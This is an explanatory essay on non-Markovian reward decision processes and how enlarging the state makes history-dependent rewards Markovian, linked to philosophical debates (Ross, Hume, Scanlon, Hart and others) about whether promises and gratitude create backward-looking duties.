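# Non-Markovian rewards: making history-dependent objectives Markovian, and what this settles about promises and gratitude

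## What makes a reward depend on history?

A non-Markovian reward depends on what has happened before, not only on the present situation. Researchers in planning and machine learning use mathematical models of an agent that acts repeatedly and collects rewards. In the standard models, each reward depends only on the present situation and the present action, but many ordinary aims also depend on history. For example, handing someone ten pounds is a repayment if that person lent you the money yesterday and a gift if there was no loan, though the two acts can look identical.

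Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a general method for handling history-dependent aims. They add a record of the relevant past to the description of the present, and the standard models apply again. Moral philosophers have long claimed that promises and gratitude give people backward-looking reasons, which consist in a past event such as making a promise or receiving a favour. The method seems to answer this claim, but judging whether it does requires a precise understanding of the standard model.

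### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The agent then receives a numerical reward $R(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

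*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), describes a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can counts as a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery can run it flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

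A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does. In the simplest kind, a stationary policy, the current state alone settles the action: search when high, recharge when low. Policies compete on expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

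At $\gamma = 0.9$, a can that turns up two steps later than another is worth 0.81 times as much. Because the transitions are random, the agent can only aim to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over everything that might happen.

The Markov property is the assumption that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier affects the probabilities of the next state and the next reward. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, taking further past states into account leaves the transition probabilities and expected rewards unchanged. It does not matter, for example, how the can robot came to have a low battery. This assumption greatly reduces the work of planning. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's result that, with an unlimited future and discounting, some stationary policy, which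 chooses each action from the current state alone, is the best one from every starting state. A planner with two states therefore has only two decisions to make, rather than a separate one for each of the more than a million possible sequences of twenty such states.

Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, call the Markov property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". A modeller chooses what the state records, and the property holds if the state includes everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. Suppose the can robot's battery wears out with age. Then the charge levels "high" and "low" are not enough to predict what happens next, and the modeller can restore the property by adding the battery's age to the state.

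### Rewards on whole histories

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, argued that the assumption often fails, and for rewards especially, because people frequently want to reward behaviour that extends over time. The model that goes back to their paper is the non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. It differs from an MDP in one place. Write $S$ for the set of states, $A$ for the set of actions and $(S \times A)^*$ for the set of all finite sequences of state-action pairs. Then

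$$R : S \times A \to \mathbb{R} \quad \text{becomes} \quad R : (S \times A)^* \to \mathbb{R}.$$

In a non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), the reward function takes a history, the finite sequence of states and actions so far, as its input. Two histories that end in the same state and action can therefore earn different rewards. The transition probabilities still depend only on the current state and action. The best action may depend on the history, so a policy for an NMRDP assigns actions to histories.

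Definitions differ slightly on whether the history includes actions. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) let the reward depend on the sequence of states but not on the actions. This hardly matters for a robot on a grid, but it matters for promises, because promising is an action that may leave the agent's surroundings unchanged. *Regular Decision Processes*, by Brafman and De Giacomo, solves this by recording the last action in each step of the sequence.

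*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives a two-state example of an NMRDP. A goal is false in state $s_0$ and true in state $s_1$. From $s_0$, one action reaches $s_1$ with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5; from $s_1$, the agent can stay or go back. The agent earns a reward only the first time the goal comes true. The sequence $s_0, s_1$ therefore earns the reward at its last step, while $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$ earns nothing at its last step. Both end in $s_1$, so no fixed reward for $s_1$ can fit both cases. History also changes the value of being in $s_0$. Suppose the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that starts in $s_0$ has an expected return of about 0.82 if it keeps trying the action that succeeds with probability 0.5, and about 0.47 if it keeps trying the other. Once it has reached $s_1$ and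 gone back to $s_0$, it can earn nothing more, so its choice of action no longer matters.

Thiébaux and colleagues also imagine a care robot that earns a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and a penalty if the patient takes it twice in that time. The second pill may look just like the first, but the penalty depends on the time between them.

The favourite example in this literature comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020), which describes a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. An agent that treats this reward as Markovian may learn to make coffee always or never, whatever the user asks for, depending on how often requests come and how large the penalty is for making coffee. In an invented example, a wanted cup earns 10 and making any cup carries a penalty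 of 3. If someone is waiting for coffee half the time, a cup made without checking for a request gains 2 on average, so the agent always makes coffee. If someone is waiting a fifth of the time, the same cup loses 1 on average, so the agent never makes it.

Gaon and Brafman note that the coffee reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. If the state also records whether an order is outstanding, the reward is Markovian. The same is true of every example, because a reward is non-Markovian relative to some description of the state, as one would expect if the Markov property is a restriction on states.

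Fairness often depends on history in the same way, as *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) points out. In its small example, someone hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them on the spot. The present scene doesn't show who should get the next one, so the person needs a count of how many each child has had. In its larger example, two countries are to receive 80,000 doses of vaccine. One plan ships 20,000 a month to the first country for two months, then 20,000 a month to the second for two months. The other ships 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, so a judge who looks only at the final totals must call them equally fair, even though the first plan leaves the second country with nothing for two months. How much of the past is needed depends on the objective, since final totals are enough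 for one notion of fairness but not for another.

### Two problems that look similar

The past can also matter because transition probabilities depend on it. Brafman and De Giacomo mention a restricted area that a person is more likely to enter after getting permission, and a car that is more likely to skid if it has rained and the sun hasn't come out since. In their driving example, if rain turned to frost and the cold has held, a drive has a 0.1 chance of ending at its destination with damage to the car and a 0.1 chance of not getting there at all. If it rained and has only stayed cool, each of those chances drops to 0.01. Even a driver with a simple Markovian reward, such as a fixed amount for arriving safely, would want to know last night's weather unless the state already recorded the ice on the road.

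*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes that a process can be non-Markovian in its rewards, its transitions or both. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) extended their earlier work on rewards to cover transitions as well. In an NMRDP, only the reward depends on history. The coffee machine, for example, works the same way whether or not anyone has asked for coffee. Trapasso and colleagues used this fact to build a learning algorithm whose agent learns once how the environment changes and reuses that knowledge whatever the history. On their test maps, it needed ten to a hundred times less experience than the standard methods they compared it with.

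History-dependent dynamics also differ from history-dependent rewards in a way that bears on promises. Whether dynamics depend on history is a matter of fact, even when the available data can't settle it. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's own records can't show whether lateness on that route carries over into the next period, because they contain no shipment sent just after a late one. By contrast, whoever sets the task decides whether a requested coffee should earn more than an unrequested one.

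An agent may also need its history because it cannot fully observe the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a large office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. They model such cases as partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs, in which the agent receives an observation in place of the state. Their small example has four cells in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts in one of the look-alike cells, each with probability one third. It moves east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. Now the first cell has probability 0.10 and the second and fourth have 0.45 each. This list of probabilities is the robot's belief state, and it contains everything from the past that helps determine where the robot is.

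The lost robot needs its memory to work out where it is, and a legible sign on the wall would serve it better. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an office grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent always knows which square it is on, and it earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. When it steps into the office, it still cannot tell from its position whether the reward is due, and better eyesight would not help, because the reward depends on whether it visited the coffee machine first.

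The two problems can occur together, however. Trapasso and colleagues note that if a designer adds a record of the past to the state but the agent cannot observe that record, the task becomes partially observable. For example, an assistant cannot act on a recorded promise if it has no access to the record.

### One book, two histories

An assistant holds one book. Ana would get 10 units of use from it and Ben would get 11. In history A the assistant promised the book to Ana, and in history B it made no promises. The present scene is identical in both histories. Suppose that even Ana's expectations are the same, perhaps because Ana has forgotten the promise.

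In B the book should presumably go to Ben. In A there is at least a strong case for giving it to Ana, since a promise means little if one extra unit of use for somebody else is enough to override it. Can a reward that depends only on the present scene favor Ben in B and Ana in A?

Call the scene $s$. If the reward is simply the use that people get from the book, then giving it to Ana earns 10, giving it to Ben earns 11, and Ben gets it in both histories. A designer who wants the assistant to keep its promise might raise Ana's figure to 12. Now Ana gets the book in both histories, including the one in which nobody promised anything. Other figures fare no better, and looking further ahead does not help either. The expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

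$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the best expected return available from $s'$. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to how the assistant arrived at $s$. Each action therefore has the same value in A as in B, and whichever comes out ahead in one history comes out ahead in the other. The most a designer can do is to make the two actions exactly equal, and then keeping the promise is worth no more than breaking it.

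A reward on histories can subtract a penalty whenever the assistant gives the book to someone else after promising it to Ana. Any penalty above 1 puts Ana ahead in history A and leaves Ben ahead in history B.

A quicker remedy is to add a true-or-false entry to the state recording whether the assistant has promised the book to Ana. The scene with the promise and the scene without it are then different states, so an ordinary Markovian reward can give them different numbers. Gaon and Brafman hold that such a repair is always possible, except in pathological cases. Brafman and De Giacomo observe that people often treat the Markov assumption as a simple technical restriction for this reason. They object that the designer who defined the state may have known little about the environment the agent ends up in, and that the enlarged model can be exponentially bigger than a direct statement of the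 dependencies.

Those are engineering objections, and neither applies to a single entry about one book. The philosophical worry is harder to answer. With the entry in place, the assistant consults only the present state, so in one sense it no longer considers the past. But the entry is true because of something that happened, and somebody chose to record the promise and not the colour of the shirt Ana wore that day. Does writing the promise into the state remove the difficulty, or only move it into the decision about what to write there?

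## Why do promises and gratitude seem to depend on the past?

The choice between Ana and Ben is a small version of a case that the philosopher W. D. Ross used against G. E. Moore in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Moore held that an act is right if it produces more good than anything else the agent could have done. His view is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences, of which utilitarianism is the best known. Ross thought it was a mistake to judge acts only by what follows them. Someone who keeps a promise out of duty, he wrote, "thinks in fact much more of the past than of the future". The act seems right to this person because they promised, and usually for no other reason.

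Ross sorts duties by the facts they rest on. Fidelity, the duty to keep promises, and reparation, the duty to make up for wrongs, rest on the agent's own earlier acts. Gratitude rests on the earlier acts of other people who did the agent some service. Beneficence rests only on the fact that there are others whose lives the agent could improve, which a full description of the present is enough to establish. People make promises in order to create an obligation, whereas injuring a stranger or accepting a favour creates one only incidentally.

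Ross calls these duties prima facie, meaning that each makes an act one's duty unless a weightier consideration overrides it. For example, a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Moore would say this is because preventing the accident does more good. Ross explains it by saying that relieving distress is also a duty, and here the more pressing one. He turned to cases in which the amounts of good are nearly equal to decide between these explanations.

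### A thousand units against a thousand and one

Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good. Breaking it would let the promisor give 1,001 units to B, who was promised nothing, and the two acts are otherwise equally good. On Moore's theory, the promisor should help B. Ross thinks that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise. He also considers a case without B, in which the promisor could give A 1,001 units by doing something other than what was promised. He denies that the extra unit is enough to justify breaking the promise in this case either. The promise is therefore a reason to do a particular thing for A, and not only a reason to favour A over other people.

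A utilitarian can reply that the two acts never are otherwise equal. Keeping promises strengthens the general trust on which commerce and much else depend, and breaking them weakens it. If keeping this promise adds $x$ units in that way and breaking it costs $y$, the comparison is really between

$$1000 + x \quad \text{and} \quad 1001 - y,$$

and the promise wins. Ross answers by raising B's benefit to $1000 + x + y + z$, where $z$ can be as small as one likes. After the damage to trust, breaking the promise yields $1000 + x + z$, which is $z$ more than keeping it. Take invented figures of 20 for $x$, 30 for $y$ and 1 for $z$. Keeping the promise comes to 1,020. Breaking it gives B 1,051 and costs 30 in trust, which leaves 1,021. The utilitarian now has to say that the promise should go, for the sake of one unit. (A consequentialist could also change the sums by counting promise-keeping as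 a good in its own right, as Philip Pettit has suggested.)

Ross suspects that utilitarians exaggerate how much one broken promise damages general trust. To remove that effect, he imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has promised the other something. Nothing the promiser does can affect anyone's confidence in promises, but Ross thinks he still has a duty to keep his promise. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, recounts a related case from Ross's later book, *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). B promises the dying A to pass A's property on to C. C knows nothing about the promise, and D would make better use of the property. Ross denies that honest people would settle the matter by asking who would use the property best.

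These cases prove less than they may seem to. Liberman points out that the argument about 1,001 units is directed at the claim that the utilitarian principle is self-evident, and doesn't show that the principle is false. Thomas Carson objected that he could not think of any actual choice in which the sums would come out at exactly 1,000 and 1,001. Alastair Norcross finds it hard to describe any case in detail in which breaking the promise is both obviously better and obviously wrong. He also offers an explanation for why people feel they should keep deathbed promises. Someone of good character would find it hard to break one even when breaking it was right, so people who think about such cases may confuse what a good person would do with what is right.

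### Promises that do no good

Liberman gives a concrete case in which Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on an aeroplane that has been stuck on the tarmac for several hours. Brendan, exasperated, asks Alyssa to promise to write a one-star review of the airline, and she agrees. Brendan will never find out whether she wrote it, and nobody else heard the promise. One more bad review will make no difference to the airline. Alyssa already breaks casual promises so easily that breaking another won't change her habits. Writing the review would take a few minutes and remind her of a miserable afternoon, so the world is very slightly better if she doesn't. Liberman judges that she has at least a weak obligation to write it, simply because she promised.

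The promise has left almost nothing behind in the present except Alyssa's memory, so the case is a better test than Ross's arithmetic. But the intuition is faint, and Liberman concedes that reactions may be murky when so little is at stake. Peter Singer answers such examples by saying that a convinced utilitarian will give up an ordinary moral conviction sooner than the theory. Liberman notes that the critics are equally unwilling to give up their convictions for a principle they never found compelling, so more examples are unlikely to end the argument.

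David Owens holds that breaking a promise can wrong someone even when it harms nobody and keeping the promise would have benefited nobody. He calls these cases bare wrongings. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind deny that there are any. Their test case is Yuri, who promises Zora that he will count the blades of grass in his garden, though both know there is no reason to do so. They hold that Yuri has no obligation to count, and has not even made a real promise. On their account, every promise has a "point", a reason the promisor already had to do the thing for the promisee's sake and communicates by promising. Promising strengthens this reason and protects it against some competing reasons, but cannot create a reason where there was none.

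This explains cases that the past promise alone does not. A violinist has promised her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her obligation weakens as the neighbour goes deaf. A man has promised a wooden model ship to a fellow collector, who then loses all interest in ships, sells her collection and wants the model for kindling. He may keep it, even if she insists. Neither promise has been withdrawn, so a past promise is not enough for a present duty.

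The past still makes a difference on this account. While Harper can hear, every violinist in the building has a reason to spare him on Sundays, and Grace's is stronger because she promised. Alyssa's promise probably passes the test too, since Riedener and Schwind allow that even a silly wish gives other people some reason to satisfy it, and Brendan did want the review. Ross could either accept or deny that pointless promises bind. *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)* suggests that he would lose nothing by dropping the condition that keeping a promise must produce some good.

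### A promise nobody remembers

In the story of the book, Ana may have forgotten the promise. Suppose that the person who made it has forgotten too, and that nobody else ever heard of it. Theories of promising disagree about whether there is still a duty to give Ana the book, depending on whether they base the duty on the promise itself or only on its effects. Blame is a separate question, because Ross distinguishes the right act from the act for which a person deserves no blame, and an honest lapse of memory can greatly reduce the blame for a broken promise.

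Many consequentialists start from the expectations a promise creates. A promise leads the promisee to count on something, and people are hurt when something they counted on fails them. John Stuart Mill thought few hurts were greater. Jan Narveson adds that a promisee gains from being able to look forward to a thing and plan around it. P. S. Atiyah, who did not hold this account, credited it with explaining why a promise binds only if the promisee hears and accepts it, and why a promise obtained by fraud does not bind.

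On this account the forgotten promise has lost its force. Nobody expects the book or will be disappointed, so Ben should have it. Narveson seems content with such results, since he claims that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise once it was clear that the promisee no longer cared. Singer wants people to have a habit of keeping promises, but to break one when keeping it would clearly do more harm than good. Henry Sidgwick was stricter, because he thought it so important for people to be able to rely on one another that almost no advantage could make up for breaking a definite promise, but that reason doesn't apply here because nobody is relying on this promise.

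Ana's earlier reliance on the promise could still matter. If she turned down a cheap copy last week because she was expecting this one, she now has no copy, whether or not she remembers why. But her lack of a copy is a present fact, and a utilitarian would already have counted it in the ten units of use she would get from the book.

T. M. Scanlon gives expectations a different role. His Principle F, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect something, knows that the other wants to be sure of it, and acts to provide that assurance, and both of them know all this. The first person must then do the thing, unless the other consents to its not being done or there is some special justification. The conditions that trigger the duty all concern the time of the promise. Read literally, the principle does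 not release anyone merely because the expectation has faded, so Ana's forgotten promise would still bind. *Promises* nonetheless counts promises to the dead as a difficulty for expectation accounts in general, because the dead expect nothing.

David Hume explained the duty to keep promises through the social practice of promising. Two farmers would both gain by helping with each other's harvests, but whoever gets help first has little reason to return it, and the other can foresee this. A convention of promising solves the problem because anyone who breaks a promise risks never being trusted again. That risk disappears when everyone has forgotten the promise, and a breach that nobody notices can hardly weaken the practice. Hume might not deny that the duty remains, however, because on the encyclopedia's reading he traces it to moral feelings that the practice encourages, not to the damage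 that a breach does.

For John Rawls, someone who makes a promise uses a just institution whose central rule is to keep one's promises, and breaking that rule after enjoying the institution's benefits is free-riding. This is true even if nobody remembers the promise, unless the rule excuses forgetting.

Brad Hooker tries to derive backward-looking duties from forward-looking reasons. In his rule-consequentialism, as Liberman describes it, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. Hooker thinks this code would need a stricter rule than one that makes a promise binding only when keeping it does somebody some good. Keeping promises is often a nuisance, so under the weaker rule promisors would talk themselves into believing that theirs did no good, and promisees would have little assurance that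 promises would be kept.

An exception for promises that the promisee has forgotten looks just as easy to abuse, so Hooker's code would probably still require the promisor to give Ana the book. Once the promisor has forgotten as well, the rule can't guide anybody, and an excuse for honest forgetting would do promisees little harm. Liberman worries that the same argument would abolish excuses that everybody wants to keep, since people could just as easily persuade themselves that a promise rested on false information or conflicted with a more important duty.

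Normative-power theories give the past event the largest role. They treat promising as a power to create obligations by saying so, without relying on expectations or conventions. Hume found this mysterious and compared it to transubstantiation. H. L. A. Hart revived the idea in 1955 by describing a promise as giving the promisee temporary authority over what the promisor does in one particular matter. Joseph Raz justifies the power by the greater control it gives people over their lives, and Seana Shiffrin by its place in close relationships. Owens thinks that people often want this authority for its own sake. Someone who has been promised a lift home has the right to require it, and may value that right apart from knowing how they will get home.

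If promising is such a power, the forgotten promise still binds. Ana acquired a right when she accepted the promise, and she has not given it up. A person can have a right without knowing it, as an heir does who has never heard of the will. James Taylor objects that theories like Owens's cannot account for promises to dead or absent people, who cannot exercise authority over anyone. Ana, however, could exercise her authority if somebody reminded her of the promise.

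### What the promisee can do

If the promise still binds, a promisor who gives the book to Ben does something wrong and also wrongs Ana. Philosophers call a duty that one person owes to another a directed duty. Segal (2025), in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*, describes some signs of such a duty. Other people can remind the promisor of the promise, but only the person owed the duty has the standing to protest a breach, and any apology or compensation should go to that person. Suppose you promise a friend some apples, and the friend lets a third person believe they will get the apples for a pie. If you keep the apples, you set back the interests of both but owe an apology only to your friend.

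Consequentialist theories have trouble with this. Ross complained that Moore's theory treats the people around us only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be our promisees, creditors or friends. Michael Smith adds that if kept promises have the same value for everyone, a promisor has no special reason to put their own promises ahead of other people's. Practice accounts have a similar problem. Scanlon points out that if breaking a promise is wrong because it damages the practice of promising, the victims are everyone who relies on that practice, yet the person with the real complaint is the one who didn't get what they were promised.

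The promisee can also release the promisor. Thomas Hobbes inferred that nobody can be bound by a promise to himself, because whoever can bind can also release. Release makes a duty depend on the order of events. If Ana accepts a promise on Monday and releases the promisor on Tuesday, there is no duty on Wednesday, and a new promise on Thursday brings it back, though the book may sit on the same shelf throughout. A promisee who has merely stopped caring hasn't released anyone. Narveson and Hart therefore disagree about this case as well as the forgotten promise, since Narveson thinks it matters whether the promisee still cares, while Hart thinks the promisee's decision is what counts.

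Someone who breaks a promise still has duties because of it. Ross says that even when it is right to break a promise, we feel some compunction and recognize a duty to make it up to the promisee. Lovett and Riedener (2024), in *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, discuss someone who has promised to collect a friend from the airport and doesn't. This person should at least tell the friend and apologize, and perhaps pay for a taxi.

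How much of the original duty remains after a breach depends on why the promise mattered. Riedener and Schwind compare two cases. Nathan promised his children to give up tobacco, then smoked a few cigarettes at a party. He still has a duty not to smoke, because the promise was meant to protect his health and smoking still endangers it. Melody promised Lynn sexual fidelity, then ruined the relationship with a long affair. She owes an apology and perhaps some reparation, but she has no duty to stay celibate after they separate, because the trust that the promise served is gone.

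### What the benefactor meant

A person can owe gratitude, unlike fidelity, without having agreed to anything. Lovett and Riedener describe someone who is harassed while walking home at night. A stranger comes over, concerned, and asks whether everything is all right, and the harasser leaves. The walker should feel warmly towards the stranger and be ready to help in return. Lovett and Riedener think the walker would owe no gratitude if the stranger had stepped in only to be owed a favour, and owes more if the stranger had no duty to step in.

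The benefit can be the same in all these versions, so a record of who helped whom is not enough to settle what gratitude requires. The record would also have to include why the helper acted, and perhaps whether they had to.

Lovett and Riedener explain gratitude by the principle that people have reason to respond to good and bad things generally, and stronger reason when they are "in contact" with them. On their view, benevolent people deserve to have their lives go well, and someone who has benefited from a person's benevolence is in contact with it, so the beneficiary has stronger reason than others to help that person. For this purpose they count past experiences among the facts that make up a person, so an old kindness can still matter. They acknowledge the objection that stronger reasons to help someone may not amount to a duty owed to that person.

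For Ross, the duty of gratitude requires returning a favour but not having any particular feeling, because he insists that we can have a duty to act but not a duty to have a motive. He admits that "gratitude" properly names a state of motivation, and uses it loosely to mean returning services, whatever the motive. On that usage, someone who repays a kindness resentfully has done their duty.

Segal treats the act as an expression of appreciation, so beneficiaries can usually choose what to do. A driver whose friend picks them up in the middle of the night after a breakdown might buy the friend dinner or help with a home renovation. Requiring a fixed return would turn the favour into a transaction. Sometimes, though, only one act will do. Segal borrows a case in which Y once saved X's life, and the two have not met since. X now plans a shop that will put Y out of business, although another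 site would be only marginally less profitable, and Y asks X not to build it. X can show appreciation for the rescue only by agreeing, not by sending flowers or a cheque.

Gratitude also gives the benefactor less control than a promise gives the promisee. Segal notes that a benefactor can protest a beneficiary's ingratitude but cannot demand gratitude, and that some philosophers have argued that benefactors cannot waive it either.

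Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can owe thanks for something they were already due. Many say no. One argument is that to feel grateful for something is to see it as something one had no claim to. In one of Segal's counterexamples, a swimmer is caught in a riptide, and a strong swimmer with rescue training is nearby in a small boat. The rescue would be hard but would carry no significant risk, so the person in the boat owes it to the swimmer to try. The swimmer surely still owes thanks afterwards. Segal's explanation is that some duties, including duties to help and to apologize, require people to show good will, and good will is what calls for gratitude. Other duties, roughly those that a person can discharge by outward conduct alone, may not call for thanks.

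This is compatible with Lovett and Riedener's claim that we owe more to people who go beyond their duty, since a rescuer may deserve some gratitude for help that was required and more for help that wasn't. The rescue case is persuasive, and if Segal is right about it, we cannot tell whether someone owes gratitude just by checking whether the benefactor did more than duty required.

### Four claims about the past

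The view that promises and gratitude depend on the past combines four claims, and one can accept some without the others.

1. Verdicts vary with the past. Two histories can end in the same present scene and still call for different acts. Almost everybody agrees if the scene leaves out what people remember and expect. Once it includes those things, Narveson and Singer have room to disagree.

2. The past event itself is the reason, and not the traces it has left in memories, expectations or losses. Ross and the normative-power theorists hold this. Hooker can accept that verdicts vary with the past and still justify them by the good that a rule does.

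3. The agent owes the duty to a particular person. That person can complain of a breach and should receive any apology, and a promisee can also cancel the duty. An agent could do the right thing every time without owing it to anyone.

4. The right motive or attitude matters. A benefactor's good will helps to determine whether there is a debt of gratitude at all, and on Segal's view a response without appreciation does not properly repay it. Ross disagrees about the response, because he confines duty to acts, and most people would agree with him that a promise kept grudgingly is still a promise kept.

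## Why does enlarging the state make any such reward Markovian?

Adding one true-or-false entry about a promise to the state was enough to make the reward for Ana's book Markovian. Any reward that depends on the history so far can be made Markovian by adding a record of the past to the state. The simplest proof adds the entire history.

### The whole history as the state

Write $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$ for the history up to and including the current state, and treat $h_t$ itself as the state of a new process. For taking action $a$ now, the new process pays the same amount as the NMRDP:

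$$R'(h_t, a) = R(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a).$$

On the left, this amount depends only on the current state and the current action, because the current state is now $h_t$. The transitions need checking too, since the state has a new part and its next value must also be predictable from the present. It is, because the next history is always the present one with one more step attached:

$$P'(h' \mid h_t, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s_t, a) & \text{if } h' = (h_t, a, s') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

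Both formulas depend only on $h_t$ and $a$, so the reward and the dynamics are Markovian, which completes the proof. A policy on histories is already a stationary policy on the new states, and its return is unchanged.

*Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) applies the same construction to processes whose dynamics also depend on history. The proof is nearly the same, with $P(s' \mid h_t, a)$ replacing $P(s' \mid s_t, a)$, and the result is still Markovian.

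However, the new process is nearly useless for planning or learning because it has too many states. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions in the original process, there are up to $|S|^{t+1}|A|^t$ histories of length $t$. Ten states and four actions give about $10^{17}$ histories after ten steps. If the task has no time limit, the new process has infinitely many states, so a designer could not write the reward as a table.

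A learner also has the problem that no full history recurs within a run, because each is one step longer than the last. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state improves its estimates by returning to the same state, which never happens here. If an assistant has made and kept a thousand promises, its thousand histories are all different, so nothing it learned from one carries over to another. Restarting from the same point helps only for the first few steps, because after that there are far more histories than anyone could try, so a useful record has to leave some of the history out.

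### What counts as an equivalent MDP

Bacchus and colleagues wanted to automatically build enlarged states that hold just enough history, because designing them by hand is often difficult. They first had to define when a smaller model is a faithful substitute for the original. Thiébaux and colleagues restate this definition for rewards that depend on the sequence of states. An ordinary MDP with enlarged states, starting in $s_0'$, is equivalent to an NMRDP with initial state $s_0$ if there is a function $\tau$ that meets four conditions. This function maps each enlarged state to an original state, in effect by removing the recorded history.

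1. The two processes start in the same place: $\tau(s_0') = s_0$.

2. In every enlarged state $s'$, the agent has the same actions available as in $\tau(s')$.

3. Suppose some action can take the agent from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Then for every enlarged state $s_1'$ that contains $s_1$, there is exactly one enlarged state $s_2'$ that contains $s_2$ and satisfies $\Pr'(s_1', a, s_2') = \Pr(s_1, a, s_2)$ for every available action $a$.

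4. Take any possible sequence of original states from $s_0$, and the matching sequence of enlarged states from $s_0'$. At every step $i$, the reward $R'$ of the current enlarged state equals the reward $R$ of the whole original sequence up to step $i$.

The third condition keeps the original probabilities, so adding a record does not change how the world behaves. The words "exactly one" also mean that the old record and the latest step together determine the new record. In the fourth condition, one side of the equation depends on a single enlarged state and the other on the entire past, so they can agree only if the record has captured whatever the reward depends on.

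Given these conditions, policies keep their value in translation. Take a stationary policy $\pi'$ for the MDP. To use it in the NMRDP, follow the history so far through the enlarged states, see which one it ends in, and do what $\pi'$ prescribes there. This defines a policy $\pi$ on histories, and Thiébaux and colleagues state the result as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = V_{\pi'}(s_0').$$

The first three conditions pair each possible sequence of original states with exactly one sequence of enlarged states. The two policies choose the same action at every step of the paired sequences, so both sequences have the same probability. The fourth condition gives both sequences the same reward at every step, so their discounted sums are equal. The average discounted sum over all sequences is therefore the same for both policies.

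The best stationary policy for the MDP, once translated, is at least as good as any policy for the NMRDP, including any that the translation cannot produce. This is because every policy on histories in the NMRDP has a counterpart in the MDP with the same value, and by Howard's result some stationary policy in the MDP does at least as well as that counterpart. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives this as a theorem and credits it to the 1996 paper. Its definition also has a second function, which assigns a starting record to each original state, so that it covers every starting point and not only $s_0$.

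### One extra bit

In Thiébaux and colleagues' two-state example, the agent earns a reward only the first time a goal comes true. One added bit, recording whether the goal was true at any earlier step, is enough to make this reward Markovian. The equivalent MDP has four states.

| Enlarged state | Goal true now? | Goal true earlier? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0'$ | no | no | 0 |
| $s_1'$ | yes | no | 1 |
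| $s_2'$ | no | yes | 0 |
| $s_3'$ | yes | yes | 0 |

The agent starts in $s_0'$ and moves to $s_1'$ when it first succeeds. If it then stays, it moves to $s_3'$, and if it goes back, it moves to $s_2'$. From then on it can only move between $s_2'$ and $s_3'$. The original sequence $s_0, s_1, s_0, s_1$ becomes $s_0', s_1', s_2', s_3'$ and earns 0, 1, 0, 0, as it should. The probabilities are unchanged, so action $b$ still leads from $s_0'$ to $s_1'$, and from $s_2'$ to $s_3'$, with probability 0.5.

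An agent can now find the best action by ordinary means. If it keeps trying an action that succeeds with probability $p$, its expected return $V$ from $s_0'$ satisfies

$$V = \gamma\,[\,p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,V\,], \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives the earlier figures of about 0.82 for action $b$ and 0.47 for action $a$, which succeeds one time in ten.

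Without the bit, a designer might attach a reward of 1 to $s_1$. The agent then earns 1 at every step it spends there, so from its arrival onwards staying is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. From the start, the plan of reaching $s_1$ and staying is worth about 8.2, ten times the correct figure. The agent now strongly prefers staying to going back, although the intended reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

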